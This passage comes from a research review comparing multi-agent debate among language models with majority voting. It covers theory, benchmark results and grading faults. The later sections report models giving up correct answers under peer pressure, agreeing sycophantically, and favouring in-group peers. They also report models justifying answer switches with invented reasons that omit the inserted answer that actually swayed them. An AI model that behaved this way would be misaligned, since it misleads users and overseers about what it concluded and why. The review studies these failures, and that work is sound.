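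The proof assumes that the replies a debater reads come from peers whose average belief equals its own, as with identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that each reply counts the same, however good its argument is. This second assumption rules out the ability to tell good arguments from bad, which debate is supposed to exploit. The theorem therefore shows that debate can't help models that merely count answers. Only an experiment can show whether real models also judge the arguments.

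Choi and colleagues tested this by tracking the five copies' average accuracy from round to round, and they describe it as essentially flat. That is true for medicine, common sense, continuations and preferences. But in formal logic, the Qwen copies' average accuracy fell from 49% after the first exchange to 40% after the fifth. In arithmetic, a copy working alone was right 81% of the time, but the average after one exchange was 54%. Reading other replies seems to have made the copies less accurate there, which the theorem does not predict. But replies were limited to 512 tokens, so some of the lost answers may have been cut off.

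### When an argument can outweigh a majority

Hu and colleagues (2025) started from different assumptions and proved that debate can beat a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two theorems. In Hu's model, each reply is evidence about an underlying concept, such as the correct way to understand the question. A debater weighs each reply by how probable it would be under each concept, so one strong argument can outweigh several weak ones.

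For example, suppose a question has two interpretations that seem equally likely at first. Two replies support the wrong one, but with such weak arguments that each is only 1.5 times as probable under the wrong interpretation as under the right one. A third reply contains a careful argument that is nine times as probable under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. The odds in favour of the right interpretation are then 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, or a probability of 80%, even though a majority vote would have chosen the wrong one.

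The theorem requires at least one first reply to fit the true concept better than any other concept. That condition fails on questions that every model gets wrong in the same way. The theorem also requires the replies to be independent once the concept is fixed. If two models have learned the same false claim from the web, they may give the same convincing but wrong argument, and the calculation would count that argument twice. Finally, the theorem assumes that models weigh arguments in this way, which is the point in dispute.

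Yoa and colleagues consider the two theorems compatible. In their view, debate is neutral when the models are alike and helpful when at least one reply is especially informative, most simply because it is right. But a right reply helps only if the models give it more weight than the wrong ones, and in the GSM8K test with Qwen they evidently didn't do so reliably. The vote on the first answers was right 94% of the time, so at least 94% of the debates began with a right answer in the group, yet the best debate scored only 90%.

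Land's puzzle system offers some evidence that stronger models can beat a vote by reading the reasoning behind the candidate answers, as its judges did. This was not a debate, though, because the judges didn't first answer the puzzle themselves and then revise.

Debate could also help with forecasting when the models have found different facts. If two models had independent evidence, a plain average of their forecasts would be too cautious. They could correct this by reading each other's evidence, but they would have to recognise that it was independent.

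### Debates between different models

The mathematics only partly supports a common reply to Choi's results, which is that copies of one model have little to learn from each other and different models would do better. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief stays constant even when the debaters' beliefs differ, as long as they all read every reply and are equally hard to persuade. A debater is harder to persuade if its counts add up to a larger total, because each new reply then changes its belief less.

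Suppose the better of two debaters answers correctly with probability 0.9 and the weaker with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.6. The table shows each debater's expected belief after reading both answers.

| | Better debater | Weaker debater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After, if both have total counts of 10 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| After, if the totals are 10 for the better and 2 for the weaker | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
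| After, if the totals are 2 for the better and 10 for the weaker | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In this model of debate, mixing language models therefore helps only if the more accurate debater is also less likely to switch to the other's answer. If the less accurate one is less likely to switch, debate makes the results worse.

In Choi and colleagues' experiment with "heterogeneous" debaters, all the debaters were copies of one Qwen model told to act as a mathematician, a lawyer, a doctor and so on, so the experiment doesn't test different models. The vote beat every debate on GSM8K. On the medical questions, the best debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

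Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did test different models. They formed 80 teams of three from small open models by eleven developers, with no two members from the same generation of the same developer's models. Each member answered and then revised twice, giving nine replies per team. As a control, the same three models each answered three times independently, and a majority vote chose among the nine answers. They also tried teams that included one model twice. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics tests, a general exam (MMLU) and common-sense questions.

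| Team | Debate | Vote on the same number of replies | Debate minus vote, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 (−1.61 to −0.52) |
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 (−5.33 to −0.65) |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 (−4.62 to +1.02) |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 (−0.39 to +0.50) |
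| Four models, the weakest one twice | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 (−0.34 to +1.41) |

The result for three different models was similar on a second set of questions, where debate scored 0.93 points below the vote. Counting replies also understates the computation debate uses, because every model has to process the others' replies in each round. Copies of one model processed 3.4 times as many tokens in a debate as in the matching vote.

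Debate improved on the models' first answers, but it did no better than asking the same models again without discussion. Ferreira and colleagues tracked accuracy in ten of the teams as they added rounds. A vote on the three first answers scored 84.6%, and a vote after one exchange scored 87.2%. Further rounds made almost no difference. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model.

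This seems to conflict with Choi's finding that a vote on the first answers beats debate. One possible reason is that Choi's vote used five answers and this one used only three. Three different models can give three different answers, which leaves no majority.

Weighting could also have made the vote stronger. When Ferreira and colleagues gave more accurate models more weight, the vote's lead over teams of three grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points, and it was just as large on new questions with the same weights. For multiple-choice questions with K options, a model with accuracy p should get the weight log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)), instead of the log(p/(1 − p)) used for yes/no questions. A model that is right 40% of the time on five-option questions does much better than chance, and the multiple-choice formula gives it a positive weight. The yes/no formula gives it a negative weight, so its votes would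 count against the answers it chose.

Several weak or middling teams beat their own best member by at least ten points on a test, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from having different models. The best member answered only once, and a single model can improve a lot by voting on several of its own answers. On common-sense questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 26% with one answer and 69% with a vote on nine.

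Stronger models may get more out of debate. Ferreira and colleagues sorted the teams of three into ten groups by the strength of their members. Debate beat the vote by a statistically significant margin only in the group made up entirely of strong models. The margin was 0.44 points, and with ten groups tested, the result could be chance. Their pool contains none of the leading commercial models of 2026, and the only commercial model in Choi's comparison is GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues used stronger models from 2025 in their clinical teams but did not compare them with a plain vote. Whether debate among today's best models would beat a vote using the same resources is therefore still unknown.

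### Faults that changed the result

In several of these comparisons, the program running or grading the test put one side at a disadvantage. In Choi and colleagues' GSM8K test with Qwen, debate scored 75% and the vote 67% under the rules that Du and colleagues had used to extract answers. When Choi and colleagues told the models to write their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and the vote 94%. They suspect that similar extraction errors explain part of the advantage that earlier studies reported for debate.

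Long debates can also exceed a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Models that reason at length can fill the window in a few rounds of replies and then return an empty answer, which the grader counts as wrong. In Ferreira's tests with copies of one model, debate at first trailed the matching vote by 1.84 points. With a larger window, the difference was 0.06 points, so the small window caused almost all of debate's apparent failure.

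Another fault, by contrast, favored debate. Some models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply when they should have had 40,960, so they often ran out of space before reaching an answer. This hurt the vote more, because debaters could still adopt a peer's answer in a later round. With this fault, debate led the vote by 3.2 points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, although the difference was not statistically significant. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

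### Giving confident replies more weight

If just counting answers gains nothing, debaters might do better by giving more weight to replies from confident peers. In the example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose a right answer adds 1.5 to its count and a wrong one adds 0.5, because models are more confident when right. The expected belief then rises from 0.60 to 0.63. If models are instead more confident when wrong, so that the weights are reversed, the expected belief falls to 0.57.

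In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version. If the debaters are alike, all of them read one another, and they are right more often when they are more confident, then the expected belief in the right answer increases each round. Since language models are often confidently wrong, Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state a confidence from 0 to 10 that matched their accuracy, and to use the other debaters' scores when revising their answers.

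They also changed how the debate starts. The model first gives ten answers, and a program picks five of them as the debaters' starting answers, including as many different answers as possible. This makes the right answer more likely to be among the five. The table gives averages over the eight test scores they report.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 69.9% | 65.3% |
| Standard debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
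| Majority vote | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Debate from varied answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate from varied answers, trained without confidence scores | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Debate from varied answers, trained with confidence scores | 75.1% | 70.6% |

The full method beat the vote by about 2.5 points with both models. It also beat the vote on two tests not used in training, so the models had not just learned the material of particular tests.

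However, the comparison gives the debate two advantages. With five debaters and five rounds, the debate uses about 30 replies, while the vote uses five. The debaters also had extra training. The version trained without confidence scores partly controls for this training and suggests that the scores add one to two points. But a vote could use the scores too, by giving more weight to confident answers. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, so it isn't clear that the discussion was needed.

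Starting the debate from varied answers helped less than the theory might suggest. It raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen and from 74% to 90% with Llama. But without extra training, the debate beat the vote by only about one point. The debaters often didn't settle on the right answer even when it was among the starting answers. Choosing varied answers also hides how common each one was. If nine of the ten answers agree, the odd one out still becomes one of the five starting answers.

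In standard debates, Zhu and colleagues found that debating helped slightly more when the first answers were more varied. The correlation was statistically significant but only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.02 with Llama, so variety accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the gain.

### Passing on only the disagreement

Debaters could also read fewer replies. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a model that, after each round, passes on only the replies that disagree most with one another and with the majority. If three models answer A and one answers B, the others then get the case for B without three versions of the case for A. The debaters also get the confidence of each reply and the answer that won the last vote.

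When it used four copies of a model and could select any of their replies, this method had the highest average accuracy over six tests for each of the four models tried.

| | Vote | Standard debate | Debate with selected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

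These figures also flatter the debates, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds, and the vote again used fewer replies.

The gain may not come mainly from preserving disagreement. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, the standard debate scored 46.3% and the full method 79.7%, but the debate still scored 73.0% when Nguyen and colleagues told the selecting model to keep *similar* replies instead. The selecting model also removed fairly few replies, keeping an average of between 2.7 and 3.8 out of every four in the two tests where the researchers counted them.

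### Debating only when unsure

The variant that uses the least computation avoids most debates. In Yoa and colleagues' method, one model, the leader, answers first. If the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest high confidence, the process stops there. Otherwise, a second model challenges the answer, and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, another model offers support, and an expert can step in after that.

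Yoa and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than both voting and standard debate, while using only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer. A fixed vote would use more tokens than that, because it needs at least two full answers to every question.

Their method also comes with a theorem. If the leader is unsure on a share u of the questions, the models it consults give at least one good, correct reply in at least a share ρ of those cases, and reading such a reply raises the leader's chance of being right by at least δ, then accuracy rises by at least uρδ. For example, with u = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the gain is at least three percentage points. But the theorem assumes that a good reply makes the leader more accurate, and that consulting others does no harm when none of them is right. Critics of debate doubt both assumptions, so support for the method has to come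 from the experiments.

A fairer comparison for debate would be a vote that also uses extra computation only on uncertain questions. Chen's cascade works this way, and Ferreira and colleagues cite several methods that stop collecting answers once enough of them agree. A buyer deciding whether to pay for debate should compare it with one of these methods at the same total cost, counting the tokens the models read as well as those they write.

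## How models in a debate give up correct answers

The fourth premise is that discussion does not erase the models' differences before a rule for combining their answers can use them. A model with the right answer may persuade the others, but they may also persuade it to switch to a wrong one. If models often give up right answers, their answers can contain less information after a debate than before it.

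### Four reasons to change an answer

A model in a debate may answer A, read two replies that answer B, and switch to B. Its answer may have changed because of a good argument for B, or a bad one that sounded convincing. The model may also have ignored the arguments and adopted the majority answer. Or it may have been sycophantic, agreeing for the sake of agreement and against the evidence.

The new answer is B in all four cases, so the answer alone doesn't show why the model switched. Knowing whether B is right doesn't show this either, because deferring to a majority is often sensible. For example, three models might each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. When two of them disagree with the third, the two are right 70% of the time. A model that always defers will abandon a right answer in 30% of such cases, even though switching gave it the best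 chance of being right. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) therefore separates cases where the majority's answer was better than the model's own from cases where it was worse. This measures whether deferring helped, but not why the model deferred.

A model's explanation is not a reliable guide to why it changed its answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) got models to switch answers by inserting a wrong one into the prompt. The models usually justified the switch with facts about the question and did not mention the inserted answer.

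Researchers can learn more by changing what the model sees before it answers again.

| What the model sees | What a change of answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Only a request to look again | How unstable its answers are without peers |
| Reasoning about unrelated problems | The effect of a longer prompt |
| The peers' answers without their reasons | Deference to the number of peers |
| Random answers presented as the peers' | The pull of answers that carry no information |
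| An answer with no speaker | The pull of the text when there is nobody to please |
| The same answers with different group labels | The effect of who is speaking |

To tell good arguments from persuasive bad ones, researchers also have to compare how a model responds when its peers are right and when they are wrong.

### Ten groups of three models

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small and old by the standards of 2026. Each group answered samples of 100 questions from three tests and revised its answers over two rounds. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate, averaged over five repetitions.

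| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
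| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. The standard errors are as large as four points, so chance could explain many of the individual changes, but it probably doesn't explain a fall in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA.

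The group with one model of each kind improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU during the debate. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so the debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost by including the two weaker models in the vote. The group also did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone on the other two tests, both before and after the debate.

More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other two models shared it. The model may have been deferring to the majority. It could also have been guessing, since a right answer that no other model gives is more likely to be a lucky guess, which the model would drop anyway.

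Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. The idea came from research in which paying people for correct answers reduced partisan bias. The promised payoff did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that the models abandoned, and in many cases the number rose. The result doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the payoff was only a sentence in the prompt. And if a model defers because it treats the majority's answer as more likely to be right, a payoff for correct answers gives it no reason to stop.

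### Measuring sycophancy between models

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement with another model, putting harmony ahead of the task. They use three measures:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one model is right. It is the share of these that don't end with every model right.
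- The negative agreement rate measures how often a model abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score is a rating from 0 to 100 by GPT-5-mini, which judges whether a reply reasons independently or echoes the others.

The tests used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. In debates without a judge, the collapse rate was between 55% and 86% for two models and between 27% and 52% for three. These figures overstate how often models gave up correct answers, because a debate also counts as a collapse if the model with the right answer and its opponent both keep their answers to the end.

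The sycophancy score and the negative agreement rate were correlated at 0.90 across the CommonsenseQA settings. This suggests that models which abandon correct answers tend to copy other models instead of reasoning through the question again. But some of the correlation arises because both measures, by definition, rise when a model switches to another's wrong answer. GPT-5-mini is also given only the text of the debate, so it can't distinguish sycophancy from a belief that the majority is probably right.

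### Separating the peers from the prompt

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether peers' replies affect a model's answers more than a longer prompt and a second chance to answer do. They used groups of ten copies of the same small model, so their results are about peers in general, not about mixing models from different developers. Each copy revised its answer twice, either alone, after reading reasoning about unrelated problems, or after reading the other nine copies' replies to the same problem. The last two columns show how often a copy in the debate abandoned a right answer and how often it corrected a wrong one.

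| Model and test | No peers | Unrelated reasoning | Debate | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard exam subjects | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
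| Ministral-3-8B, hard exam subjects | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard exam subjects | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six cases, and in four it was significantly worse than the better of the two controls. It also used two to three times as many tokens as revising alone.

On mathematics, Ministral lost 27.6 points in the debate, but it also lost 17 in the control with unrelated reasoning, so at most about 11 points of the debate loss came from what the peers wrote about the problem. Even 11 may be too high, because many of Ministral's final replies in the debate probably ended before it had stated its answer. Judging by the token counts, those replies averaged about 338 tokens, close to the limit of 350.

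Bertalanič and Fortuna describe debates as constructive when the share of wrong answers corrected exceeds the share of right answers abandoned. That comparison is misleading when models are right more often than wrong. If a share a of the answers are right, v is the share of those that models abandon and c is the share of wrong answers that they correct, accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)c > av

For Qwen on the exam subjects, this requires *a* to be below about 59%. Qwen was already right 57% of the time with one answer, so its gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

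The reported rate of "modal sycophancy", up to 85.5%, is how often a copy of the model adopted the most common answer from the previous round. It includes cases where that answer was right, so it measures agreement with the majority rather than sycophancy.

### Influence without a speaker

Hu and Qu tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using the fact that a model can't be trying to please anyone if nobody is speaking. After a model answered, they inserted six lines of text and asked again. In the last three rows of the table, the lines asserted whichever wrong answer the model had rated most likely.

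| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect therefore occurred even without a speaker. When the repeated answer was right, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated assertion as evidence. After switching to a wrong answer, the models gave it an average probability of 0.92, so confidence measured after a discussion won't reliably reveal these mistakes.

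Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that models adopt wrong answers more often from peers labelled as members of their own group. They showed 12 open models a wrong answer given by all seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label. When the prompt assigned a model to "Group Blue", it adopted a blue majority's answer 16.4% of the time and a green majority's 4.2%. The colours are unrelated to who is right, so this gap is close to a purely social effect. When the models reasoned step by step first, the rates were 8.0% for a blue majority and 4.8% for a green one.

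Models give up correct answers more often when more peers disagree with them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. On MMLU, the models gave up 11.2% of their correct answers when faced with one wrong peer and 22.8% when faced with four. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about isolated facts, they gave up 71.0% when faced with four wrong peers. Models gave up correct answers most often on questions where they had no way to work out the answer.

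Estornell and Liu (2024) found that models in the minority tend to adopt the majority's answer whether it is right or wrong, and called this a "tyranny of the majority". *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) links this to the double counting described in the previous section, in which a debater treats matching replies as separate evidence even if they all repeat the same misconception.

### Why agreement after discussion means less

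Suppose three models answer 1,000 yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They all agree on 520 questions, and only 8 of those answers (1.5%) are wrong. On the other 480, the majority is wrong 96 times.

Now suppose the models discuss every question and the one in the minority always gives in. They then agree on all 1,000 answers, and 104 of them (10.4%) are wrong. The discussion doesn't change the majority's answer to any question, but it makes a unanimous answer almost seven times as likely to be wrong. Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell which ones the models agreed on before the discussion.

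Discussion can make agreement more reliable if good arguments raise accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) found little gain in accuracy when seven models from different developers debated whether programs were correct. On the 291 programs with readable verdicts in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate and to 99.3% after three. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs. The panel was unanimous on 8 of its 24 errors before the debate and on all 22 of its errors afterwards.

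Less information was lost on these programs than the counts suggest. Before the debate, split verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time and unanimous ones 7.0%, so a split was only a weak sign of error. But the 291 programs were mostly easy, because the judges gave more unreadable verdicts on contested ones. Among all 600 programs, a four-to-three majority was right 65.3% of the time and a larger majority 85.5%, so a close vote was a useful sign of error.

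Shu also reran the first round of debate under several conditions. The table shows how many of 280 programs got a unanimous verdict under each.

| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Only the program, in the first independent round | 121 |
| A request to look again, with no peers | 234 |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 |
| The peers' real verdicts | 251 |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasons | 263 |

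Most of the convergence happened without any contact between the judges. Showing them the real verdicts added 17 unanimous programs, and showing the reasons added 12 more. A second round of judging can therefore remove much of a panel's disagreement even if its members never communicate.

Among judges who saw random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. Shu takes this as evidence that judges follow whatever majority they see. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority of the six verdicts a judge saw would be "correct" about 99% of the time, leaving out ties. Judges who simply dropped their doubts on a second look and switched to "correct" would therefore also appear to follow the majority, which weakens the evidence.

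### Groups that talk themselves into false claims

A small bias can build up over many exchanges. If each round raises a group's average belief in a claim by two percentage points, a group that starts at 30% reaches certainty after 35 rounds, whether or not the claim is true.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured such biases in eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a peer's probability for a claim and then revised its own. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 copies of each model. The groups ended up accepting false claims for four of the models and rejecting them for the other four.

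Smaller groups of 12 real copies gave broadly similar results. After eight rounds, copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3 4B assigned the false claims average probabilities of 73% and 79%, while copies of Llama 3.1 8B assigned them 14%. Changing which copies could communicate with each other moved a group's final belief by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

The group tests used only two false claims, and the peers' messages came from a few fixed templates. The groups also never mixed models, so it is unclear whether models with opposite biases would correct each other. Dhayalkar cautions that the results may not extend to much larger models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

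### Whether newer models hold out better

None of these studies measures how often the strongest GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2026 give up correct answers in a debate. The newer models that researchers have tested vary widely. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority, compared with 39% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. After one round of Shu's debates, Kimi-K2.6 had changed 2.3% of its verdicts, Claude Haiku 7.3% and the older GPT-4o-mini 24.1%. But a judge that starts in the majority has less reason to change its verdict, so these rates depend on how often each model started in the majority as well as on how readily it conforms.

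Hussain and Nielbo found no relationship between a model's size and how often it gave in, but more accurate models gave in less often. If that pattern continues, the leading models should give in less often. Newer agents may still face social pressure, however. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of a recent breach of Hugging Face. The investigation described AI agents under strong pressure to conform to group norms, but it doesn't show how often such agents would abandon a correct answer.

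### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Recording each model's independent answer before any discussion is the best-supported precaution. It takes almost no extra work, because a debate collects these answers anyway, and it preserves the original disagreements. It also allows outside checks while they can still change the result. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and replaced one judge's vote with the outcome. This could correct the panel's verdict on two of the 291 programs when done before the debate, but changed no verdicts when done afterward.

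Hiding who gave each answer prevents favouritism, but it doesn't stop models from converging on the same answer. The judges in Shu's study saw anonymous replies in random order and still became nearly unanimous. Hiding names could even make models conform more to other developers' models. The models tested by Soffer and colleagues followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when it had no label, compared with 6.9% when it was labelled "GPT". But that test used only wrong majorities, and a model that discounts wrong answers from another developer's model may also discount right ones.

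None of these studies tests the earlier suggestion of giving each model a different document to read. In Hu and Qu's study, a wrong answer presented as a retrieved reference overturned 80.4% of right answers, about as many as the expert panel did. This suggests that one bad document could mislead the whole group once the models read each other's replies.

The evidence for mixing agreeable and disagreeable debaters is weak. Yao and colleagues told debaters how agreeable to be, on eight levels from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". On CommonsenseQA, pairs of Qwen models scored between 82.0% and 83.9% with these instructions and 83.6% without them. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1% with the instructions and 81.0% without them. Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, but the best Qwen and Llama pair consisted of two troublemakers. Even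 that pair, picked from 81 combinations after the scores were known, did worse than Qwen alone, which scored 85.5%.

Requiring a reason for every change seems more promising, but it must not stop models from accepting corrections. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong, and how often it adopted its peers' right answer when its own was wrong. The best earlier remedy they tested, a prompt that asks the model to reflect, raised the first rate by 7.9 points on MMLU but lowered the second by 15.3. The prompt therefore increases the number of correct answers only if the first situation occurs almost twice as often as the second. That may be true for the strongest model in a mixed group, but not for the weakest.

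Hussain and Nielbo also told models to change an answer only for a reason they could name, which led to the same kind of trade-off. Asking models to work through the question before answering was the exception on MMLU subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. It made them 7.2 points more likely to keep right answers and 9.6 points more likely to accept corrections. On hard science questions and isolated facts, the trade-off remained.
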